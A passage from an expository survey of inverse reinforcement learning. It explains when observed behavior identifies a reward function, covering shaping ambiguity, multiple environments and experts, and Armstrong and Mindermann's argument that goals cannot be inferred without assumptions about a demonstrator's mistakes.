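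We can always set v to 0, which leaves f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the policy written as a reward. An agent with this reward can ignore the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. A learner that returns this reward has matched the behavior perfectly without learning anything about the goal.

The two columns lead to different behavior if someone locks the door, so that "move" leaves the agent where it is. Both actions then lead to the same room, so only the immediate rewards affect the agent's choice. The choices remain 50–50 with the middle column, but with the right-hand column the agent tries to move about 71% of the time in A and 29% in B.

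Ordinary potential shaping would have preserved the optimal behavior even after the door was locked, because its rewards depend on the state the agent actually reaches. But the table assigns a reward to each state and action, based on the action's average result when the door was open. So after the door is locked, the agent in A still receives 0.307 each time it tries to leave.

### The same problem in economics

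Economists who infer people's preferences from a series of choices met this problem independently, in models of *dynamic discrete choice*. In these models the agent always takes the action with the highest payoff, but each payoff includes a random shock that the observer can't see. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities are exactly those of an entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1. An observer who sees only states and actions therefore can't tell whether the agent is responding to hidden shocks or deliberately randomizing.

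Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that behavior in such a model determines the payoffs only up to a shaping term. Economists usually resolve this by assuming that the payoff of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, is already known. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose payoff is the cost of a new engine. Setting the anchor's reward to zero gives one equation per state, which is enough to determine v and all the other rewards.

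Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, because every policy the agent might have is explained by some reward with a zero anchor. That holds for observed behavior, but the choice of anchor can affect predictions in other situations. In the two rooms, setting the reward for "stay" to zero makes every reward zero. If the agent's true rewards are those in the right-hand column, the learner will predict 50–50 choices behind the locked door, where the agent tries to leave A 71% of the time.

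Another remedy is to consider only rewards that depend on the state, not the action. Kang explains that an entropy-regularized agent's behavior then determines the rewards up to a constant, if only constant potentials give shaping terms that don't depend on the action. The two rooms meet this condition because "stay" and "move" lead to different rooms. The 50–50 policy then implies that both rooms have the same reward. Again, this conclusion depends on the assumption being true. The rewards in the right-hand column depend on the action, and if they were the true rewards, no behavior in the two rooms would reveal it.

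### Continuous states and finite records

A car's position and steering angle vary continuously, so a table with one row per state can't describe them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues) had already studied fixed-length tasks with entropy-regularized agents.

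Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes that affect only situations the agent has zero probability of meeting. For example, if a steering angle varies continuously, any exact angle has zero probability, so behavior can't determine the reward at that angle.

They also show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the edge of the road, the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. This error excludes differences in the weights that don't affect behavior, so a learner can get ever closer to the set of correct explanations without getting any closer to the true reward within that set.

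### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether a learner needs to resolve the ambiguity depends on what it will do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by grouping reward functions both by the data they produce and by the result they give in the intended use. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result.

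These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator always acts optimally and takes every optimal action with positive probability, the rewards that explain its policy have nearly the same form as in Cao and colleagues' formula. One can still choose any value for each state, but a penalty replaces the term λ log π(a|s). The penalty is zero for optimal actions and can be any positive amount for each other action, since the demonstrator never takes those.

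Skalse and colleagues also consider a demonstrator that errs less often when the error would lose more reward. Such a *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the ordinary value of each action and a larger β means fewer errors. In the three rooms with β = 10, it would stay in room 1 on about one visit in 8,000 if the rewards were (0, 0, 1), but on about 38% of visits if they were (0.85, 0, 1). An optimal agent would leave every time in both cases, so its behavior would be easier to copy but would reveal less about the goal. The errors help an observer infer the goal only if the observer's model of them is right.

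Almost any of these data sources is enough if the learner only has to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show this for optimal demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, and noisy comparisons in which a person is more likely to misjudge two runs when their rewards are close.

When outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons between them may not be enough to identify the best choice, because they show the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or toss a fair coin for 0 or 3. The coin toss is better, with an average reward of 1.5. If the 3 were 1.5 instead, the three rewards would have the same order, but the coin toss would average only 0.75 and the guaranteed reward would be better.

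Demonstrations may determine a reward precisely enough to find an optimal policy but not precisely enough for other uses. For example, a learner that has observed only a perfect demonstrator can't predict how often a Boltzmann-rational agent with the same goal would make a particular mistake, because perfect demonstrations don't show how much reward the mistake would lose.

The ambiguity is much more serious when the learner uses the reward in a new environment. Suppose a step to the right on an icy floor lands the mouse on the next square half the time and one square further the other half. A reward of 1 for either landing gives an average of 1, and so does a reward of 10 for the nearer square and −8 for the further one. No behavior on the ice can distinguish these rewards. If someone puts down sand so that the mouse always lands on the nearer square, the same step is worth 1 under the first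 reward and 10 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose some actions have different effects in the old and new environments. For any values one chooses for those actions in the new environment, some reward produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. This holds even if the learner knows the exact Q of every action in the old environment, but it requires rewards that can depend on where the agent lands. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the learner can no longer set the values this way, but it can still choose v, which was enough to change the agent's behavior behind the locked door.

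## Separating goals by changing the environment

In the two rooms, an agent with equal rewards for every action behaved like one with uneven rewards until someone locked the door. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and behavior in one environment depends only on this total. Changing where actions lead, or how much the agent discounts the future, changes the discounted value but not the immediate reward. Two reward functions that used to give the same totals may then give different ones.

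Most of the results below share strong assumptions. The learner knows what every action does in every environment, and it sees the agent's whole policy in each one, not just a sample of actions. The agent has the same reward function throughout, and it acts either optimally or with the entropy bonus that makes it choose better actions more often.

### The two rooms with a less patient agent

Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 while leaving the door unlocked creates a second environment with the same rooms, because the discount factor is part of the environment. An experimenter could produce this change by ending runs at random. If a run stops after each step with probability 4/9, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 acts as if the factor were 0.5.

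The agent with equal rewards still leaves room A half the time. The agent with uneven rewards gets an extra 0.9 for leaving A, which used to exactly offset the loss of A's higher value. With γ = 0.5, A's value is still 1 higher than B's, but discounting reduces the loss to 0.5. Leaving is now better by 0.4, so the agent leaves A with probability e^0.4/(1 + e^0.4), or about 60%. It leaves B about 40% of the time.

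A few hundred visits to A are enough to reliably tell 60% from 50%, whereas with γ = 0.9 even a billion visits would not have helped.

### Which pairs of environments are enough

Suppose two reward functions both explain an entropy-regularized agent's policy in one environment. By the formula from Cao and colleagues, their difference for state s and action a must be w(s) − γE[w(s′)], where w is the difference between the values that the two rewards give each state. If both rewards also explain the policy in another environment, the same difference must equal w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)], where the tildes mark the quantities there. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

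w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant, meaning that it has the same value in every state. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant.

The two rooms with γ = 0.9 and γ̃ = 0.5 meet this condition. The equation for staying in A becomes 0.1w(A) = 0.5w̃(A), and the one for staying in B becomes 0.1w(B) = 0.5w̃(B), so the gap between the rooms in w̃ is a fifth of the gap in w. Subtracting the equation for leaving A from the one for staying in A shows that 0.9 times the gap in w equals 0.5 times the gap in w̃. Since 0.5 times the gap in w̃ is also 0.1 times the gap in w, the gap in w must be zero, which means w is constant.

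Cao and colleagues' second theorem covers two entropy-regularized agents acting in value-distinguishing environments. Either their policies determine a shared reward function up to an added constant, or no single reward function explains both policies.

Both outcomes can occur in the two rooms. If the agent chose evenly with γ = 0.9 and A's value was D higher than B's, then with γ = 0.5 its log odds of leaving are 0.4D in A and −0.4D in B. If it leaves A 60% of the time, D is about 1, and the learner can calculate all the uneven rewards up to a constant. If it leaves both rooms 60% of the time, no value of D fits, and the learner knows that one of its assumptions was wrong, perhaps because the agent's reward had changed.

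Environments that meet the condition can still be of little use if they barely differ. With a second discount factor of 0.89, the agent with uneven rewards would leave A 50.25% of the time, and distinguishing this from 50% would take more than 400,000 visits. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies matter much more when the equations nearly fail the condition.

A deadline can replace the second environment, because the agent has fewer future steps to consider as the deadline approaches. Suppose the agent with uneven rewards makes only two decisions, and nothing after them counts. At the last decision only the immediate rewards matter, so it leaves A 71% of the time, and the learner can infer from its choices how the two actions compare in each room. The earlier decision also depends on which room is the better place to make the last one, so it reveals to the learner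 how the rooms compare. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for tasks of fixed length in which the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. The reward must stay the same from step to step, and the learner must know any reward given at the end and observe many repetitions of the task to estimate the policy at each step.

### Environments built to order

An optimal agent's choice between two actions shows only which one it prefers in each state, so two environments are usually too few. But Amin and Singh show that a small number is enough if the learner can set the transition probabilities freely. With rewards rescaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, their method has three steps.

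1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward, unless they are tied. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so a knockout tournament finds a best state among d states in about log₂ d environments. Another tournament finds a worst state.
2. Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. If the agent gambles, the state's reward is at most p. If it stays, the reward is at least p.
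3. Repeat the gambles, setting p for each state to the middle of the range still possible. Each new environment halves the range for every state.

The gambles separate the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0.85, 0, 1), which explained the same behavior in the row of three rooms. Offered an even chance of room 3 or room 2, an agent in room 1 accepts if that room's reward is 0 and declines if it is 0.85. In later gambles, the agent with reward 0.85 declines a 75% chance of room 3, accepts an 87.5% chance, and then declines an 81.25% chance. These four choices place the reward of room 1 between 0.8125 and 0.875.

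To find every reward to within ε, the method needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 20.

The method requires an agent that understands each new environment well enough to act optimally in it, and a learner that sees the agent's choice in every state. The experimenter must also be able to send a mouse from any square to any other with a chosen probability, a degree of control that Amin and Singh call unrealistic.

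### When the learner can only move walls

They therefore also consider a learner that has to choose from a limited set of environments, such as the mazes it can make by placing walls. Their greedy rule picks the maze that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the set of feasible rewards, whichever optimal policy the agent then follows. An environment never removes more volume later than it would have at the start. Because of these diminishing returns, n ln(V/ε) greedily chosen environments, where V is the initial volume, remove at least as much volume, to within ε, as any strategy can guarantee to remove with n. With ε at 1% of V, 46 greedy choices are about as good as the best 10.

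A guarantee about volume is weaker when there are many unknown rewards. With 100 of them, narrowing each one's range by less than 5% removes 99% of the volume. The guarantee also assumes the learner can find the best maze exactly, which is usually too hard to compute.

Amin and Singh let the learner watch the agent in several of the simulated 10 by 10 mazes. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5 on its worst square. For the greedy rule, they drew 10 random mazes per round and chose among them using 1,000 sampled feasible rewards. After 25 rounds, the average error on the worst square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 rounds. The difference matters because an error near 1 is as large as the difference between an empty square and one with a reward of 1.

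These figures come from 20 simulations in which the learner saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided little new information.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which demonstrations are hard to obtain and the learner can choose only from a fixed set of environments. It gives the first algorithms for choosing these environments with a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers to new environments.

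### Tasks that someone else chooses

A household robot usually can't design its own tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for the same person in one task after another. The person's reward has a constant part, such as the value of courtesy to other drivers, and a part specific to each task, such as getting into a parking space. The learner knows the task-specific part and has to infer the constant part. It proposes a policy for each task. If that policy would earn over ε less reward than the best policy, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the right behavior.

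If the learner can choose the tasks, about log(1/ε) demonstrations identify the constant part, regardless of the number of states. The learner can keep the same environment and vary only the task's reward. In each state, the person chooses between staying and going to a reference state whose reward is set to 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and adjusts it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as with the gambles.

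If someone else chooses the tasks, no method can guarantee to identify the reward, because the same task might come up every time. If it does, though, one demonstration is enough for the learner to act correctly from then on. Amin and colleagues generalize this observation into a limit on how many times the learner can surprise the demonstrator by acting suboptimally, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

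Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of rewards, that contains the true reward, and it acts on the reward at the center. After a surprise, it knows that the demonstrated policy beats its own under the true reward but not under the central one. It can therefore cut the ellipsoid through the center, discard the half that can't contain the true reward, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown rewards, each surprise multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2d+2)), and no cut removes rewards within ε/2 of the true one. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total number of surprises is at most

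2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

however many tasks there are. For 10 unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065.

Amin and colleagues also show that an adversary can force any learner into a number of surprises proportional to d log(1/ε). The adversary tests one unknown reward at a time and sets the task's reward so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong. In the example, this is roughly 17 surprises. The upper and lower limits grow with the required precision in the same way, but they differ by about a factor of d.

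These results assume that the learner can tell from the demonstration how often the person's policy visits each state. If the person shows only single runs, Amin and colleagues start each run in the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The limit then also grows with 1/ε².

The person also has to notice each bad policy. Amin and colleagues argue that a flaw the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems reasonable if the aim is to satisfy the user, but not if it is to act correctly on every input.

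### Several experts and variables they can't influence

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. If P_a and P̃_a are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, the test places the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side and stacks the results for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns. The two experts' policies determine their shared reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the experts' behavior. For the two rooms, the matrix has four columns and its rank is 3.

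For three experts, a similar matrix must have rank 3n − 1, and the pattern continues for more experts. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 random tests with 18 states and five actions. Two grids of 100 squares also met the rank condition, although they differed only in how often a move failed to go as intended. But small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so a learner that has only estimates of them needs the matrix to meet the condition by a margin that the paper specifies.

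Adding more experts doesn't help when the reward may depend on a variable that none of them can influence. Suppose a lamp over the maze goes on and off by itself. A mouse that gets extra reward whenever the lamp is on behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can control the lamp. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current one, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward can't be identified from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

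This ambiguity is harmless as long as the lamp stays out of reach. But if someone installs a switch, the mouse that likes light will use it, while a learner that has inferred the other mouse's reward will not. Amin and Singh's method avoids this problem only because the experimenter can build environments in which the agent chooses between light and dark.

Rolland and colleagues also worked out when a learner can act correctly in a new environment without knowing the reward. Every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behavior in the new environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid where wind from four directions pushed the agent around. Watching experts under different mixtures of wind was never enough to identify the reward. But after four experts, watching more did not narrow it down further, and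 a reward that fit all four gave the right policy under a new mixture.

Restricting the possible rewards can remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance, the rank was 552, short of the required 799, so the reward remained ambiguous. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly from two experts' behavior. This assumption rules out a reward for high productivity in itself.

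### Acting on what remains unknown

Sometimes no second environment is available, and the learner has to act on a set of feasible rewards. It could pick one, guard against the worst one, or average over all of them. Lazzati and Metelli favor averaging. They show that the policy with the best average result is optimal for the average reward, or *centroid*.

The centroid depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen anything. They instead distribute the weight so that every policy the demonstrator might follow gets the same share.

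For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid gives 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions. For an entropy-regularized demonstrator, the centroid is log π(a|s), apart from units, which is the short-sighted reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when every v is 0. After watching either agent in the two rooms with γ = 0.9, the learner would predict that the agent is equally likely to choose each option behind the locked door.

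Lazzati and Metelli saw the same tendency in simulated grids where the arrow actions had the opposite of their usual effect. Their learner still tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated squares. Averaging is a reasonable compromise for a learner with no other information, but it produces behavior closer to imitation than to pursuit of the demonstrator's goal.

Another option is to assume something about the reward's structure. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) allow the reward to change during a run, as it might for an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then looks for water. A deadline then no longer identifies the reward, because a different reward could explain each step. They therefore look for the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times.

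The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues starts at the end of the run and extends a single reward backward until that reward can no longer explain the policy, then introduces a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. In a 5 by 5 grid with runs of 50 steps and five changes of reward, the algorithm found all the change times when given the exact policy. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, it needed eight million runs to find them all. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only about one. Assuming that the learner sees the whole policy can therefore hide how much data it would need to estimate that policy.

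Shehab and colleagues also looked for rewards that combine as few unknown features as possible, using an approximation because the exact problem is hard. They learned rewards this way from the exact policy in an open grid. When they then added walls or squares that were hard to leave, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal behavior.

### When the learner is part of the environment

In a game, one player's policy is part of the other's environment, so a player can run experiments by changing its own behavior. Suppose rangers patrol a site half the time, and a poacher's average reward for going there is 0. The poacher might gain 1 when the rangers are away and lose 1 when they are there, or the gain and loss might both be 10. The rangers can't tell which is true by watching the poacher under this schedule, however long they watch. If they raise their patrols to 75%, the average reward falls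 to −0.5 in the first case and −5 in the second.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The follower is more likely to choose responses that are better for it. They prove that in some of these games, a leader that observes responses to only one policy cannot guarantee that it will find a nearly optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

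Their algorithm instead keeps choosing the policy whose response should reveal the most about the follower's reward. After an initial phase of exploration, the leader's loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of further rounds, so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows how consistently the follower picks better responses. The initial phase can also be very long, because its length grows exponentially with that consistency and with the size of the weights.

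In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative that Bergerault and colleagues tried, including methods that had the advantage of observing both players already at equilibrium.

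## When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Every evening a student sits down in the study, leaves for the lounge a minute later, and stays there until bedtime. The student may prefer the lounge, or may want to study and keep giving in to temptation. The methods described so far assume the demonstrator acts optimally or makes random errors of a known kind. A learner that assumes this will infer that the student prefers the lounge. Suppose it assumes the student errs at random on one evening in ten. If the student wanted to study, the probability of thirty evenings in a row in the lounge would be 10^−30.

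To infer a goal from behavior that includes mistakes, a learner also needs a model of how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the *planner*. The planner maps a reward function to a policy and includes all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner maps that reward function to that policy. The learner has to find the right pair.

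Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know the environment and the person's whole policy, so no shortage of data can explain its difficulties.

### Any goal fits any behavior

Their argument starts from the fact that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner is compatible with both, namely the one that returns that policy whatever the reward. Observed behavior therefore excludes no reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner. In the example of the three rooms in a row, the demonstrations put upper limits on the rewards of rooms 1 and 2 only because the learner assumed that the demonstrator was optimal.

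Watching the person in more environments does not reveal whether they are choosing well or badly. Amin and Singh's gambles can identify an optimal agent's reward function to any precision. But an agent that has the opposite reward function and always takes the worst available option would make the same choice in every gamble. A learner that assumed this second agent was optimal would precisely estimate the opposite of its reward function.

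Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a learner might do if it acts without knowing the goal. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which a policy's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and others that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum across all policies and reward functions.

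An example with two rooms shows why. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, totals lie between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for staying and −1 for moving, and a second gives the reverse. A policy that earns v under the first earns −v under the second, while the best policy for each earns 10. The learner's regret is therefore 10 − v under the first and 10 + v under the second, so at least one of these is 10 or more.

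The bound concerns the worst reward function, even if that function is implausible as a human goal. We can infer little from it about a learner that has good grounds for assigning some goals a higher probability than others. As with Wolpert's theorem, the natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why that fails here.

### Three explanations that always fit

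For any policy, they describe three *degenerate* pairs compatible with it. The table gives the reward function in each pair for the student, who moves when in the study and stays when in the lounge.

| Planner | Study, move | Study, stay | Lounge, move | Lounge, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the student's policy for any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
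| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The indifferent planner returns "move, stay" by definition. The greedy planner chooses 1 over 0 in each room, so it moves in the study and stays in the lounge. The anti-greedy planner chooses −1 over 0 in each room, so it takes the same actions.

On the first account the student wants nothing, so an assistant that accepted it would have no reason to do anything in particular. On the second, the student wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake, so the assistant would copy the student. On the third, everything the student does is a mistake, so the assistant would do the opposite of whatever the student does. That would happen to suit a student who wants to study, but the assistant would also try to stop the student from eating and sleeping.

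### Why a preference for simplicity does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its description length in a programming language. Their case has four steps.

1. *No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.* Anyone who has the pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and that instruction is very short.
2. *The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.* A program for the indifferent planner contains the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. For the greedy pair, the program contains the policy, a rule that gives 1 to the policy's action and 0 to the others, and a short loop that finds the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs.
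3. *Reversing a pair costs almost nothing.* If a pair is compatible with the policy, one can multiply its reward function by −1 and have its planner multiply rewards by −1 before planning. The two changes cancel. "Wants to be in the lounge and plans well" becomes "wants to avoid the lounge and plans as badly as possible", at about the same length.
4. *The pair that people would endorse is much more complex.* It has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include that difference.

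The fourth step also requires that the extra information be missing from the policy, since otherwise a short program could compute it from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is missing because judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. Any judgment of the student's mistakes therefore depends partly on who makes it and when.

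### Where the argument is weakest

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any language in which the necessary operations have short programs. The conclusion also depends on the fourth step, which is a conjecture. The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair, but they don't show that the right pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

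For a competent agent with a simple goal, the true planner and reward function may be no more complex than the indifferent planner. The mouse's policy covers far too many mazes to list, so its shortest program is probably a path-finding routine and an instruction to head for the cheese, which is already a planner and a reward function. The indifferent planner would have to contain the same program and a little more. The argument is therefore much stronger for people than for mice, but the evidence about people is indirect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the long history of failed attempts to derive human goals from human behavior, which they call indicative but not a proof.

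Even between pairs of "comparable complexity," a difference of a few bits may also matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. But when the difference is this small, which pair is shorter depends on the description language. If the language has a built-in command for finding the highest value but none for finding the lowest, the good planner is shorter than its reverse. In another language, the reverse could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the right pair could have the shortest description of all in a specially designed language. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but admit that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

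They also don't formally define a "reasonable" pair. They call a pair reasonable if it fits human judgments about rationality, and they remark that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their fourth step is therefore about which verdicts people would accept, and it leaves open whether there is a further fact about what the student wants.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If we count running time as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still as simple as before, since it only has to run the policy. The other two also stay simple if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner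 that is indifferent in the study and greedy in the lounge.

### Evidence beyond the policy

Two people with the same policy can have different thoughts, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the difference reveals the goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. If we could see that her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when the odds favor her, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first need to know which variables in the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob's behavior, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labeled program.

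Asking people what they want is easier. The student might say, "I wish I had studied." In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, this sentence is one more action, and an indifferent planner produces it along with the student's other actions. It becomes evidence about the goal only if the learner assumes that people tend to report what they want. The same is true of corrections, such as a student asking a friend to lock the lounge. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's accounts of their own rationality depend on how they are asked. This makes the accounts imprecise, but they are still useful. If the learner assumed only that people are right about their goals more often than not, it could favor a goal over its exact reverse, which it could not do from a preference for simplicity.

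A learner can also study the planner in tasks where it already knows the goal. Suppose an experimenter pays the student for being in the lounge on some evenings and in the study on others, and the student always goes to the paid room. If the learner assumes that the student wants the money, it can rule out the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever the reward, and the anti-greedy planner, which would avoid the paid room. To apply this result to ordinary evenings, the learner must also assume that the student uses the same planner when nobody is paying.

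In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tested learning a person's biases and goals in separate steps. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah's group concluded the approach faces significant practical difficulties. Another option is to start from a planner that makes only random errors and adjust it to fit the behavior, which favors planners that are close to rational.

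All these remedies add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The hope is that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from data.

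Some methods build in an assumption about how people plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again, which rules out both the indifferent planner and the perverse one. Their method can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, because a short-sighted planner would sometimes fail in that way.

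### Unlimited data and the modeling of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without using description lengths. In an essay republished in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, he poses the "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including the person's answers to every possible question. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

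He argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model of the student predicts the lounge every evening, and acting on its predictions leads there too. To do better than the student, an assistant must decide which parts of the behavior to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Two models can predict equally well but treat different parts of the behavior as mistakes, as the degenerate pairs do. More data would improve the predictions without showing which parts are mistakes.

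Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains. A person driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple model of random errors fits fairly well. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. Advances in cognitive science might help, but he thinks they are more likely to show that the question of what a human brain optimizes was not well defined. The most principled answer may be reproductive success, which no one wants an assistant to infer.

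### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, a learner has to assume some planner, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are tolerable. The learner finds a reward function that explains the observed policy under the planner it assumes, but the demonstrator used a different one. The error is tolerable if every reward function the learner might find leads to the right policies in the same environment.

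A wrong estimate of the demonstrator's noise is tolerable. Suppose a learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose choices depend on β times the value of each action, and takes β to be 1 when it is 2. It will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, which doesn't change any decision. The same holds for entropy-regularized agents if the learner is wrong about λ.

If the learner only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann model can tolerate much more error. Skalse and Abate prove that it works if and only if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. A student who wants to study but goes to the lounge on most evenings violates this condition. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator cannot tolerate any error in this strict sense, except in trivial environments.

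Errors about the environment are more dangerous. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, the inferred reward function can be far from the true one. On Skalse and Abate's scale, where 1 is the largest possible distance between two reward functions, even the smallest such mistake makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

For example, suppose the entropy-regularized agent in rooms A and B has equal rewards and a true discount factor of 0.89, so that it chooses evenly in both rooms. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain this behavior with equal rewards, or with uneven rewards like the earlier ones but with A worth 500 more than B instead of 1. At 0.89, an agent with these uneven rewards would leave A more than 99% of the time.

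This is a worst case. A learner that preferred small rewards would have chosen the equal ones. And if the learner used a discount factor of 0.9 both to infer the rewards and to plan in the same rooms, its two errors would cancel and it would reproduce the even choices. The danger is in giving the inferred reward to a planner that uses the correct discount factor.

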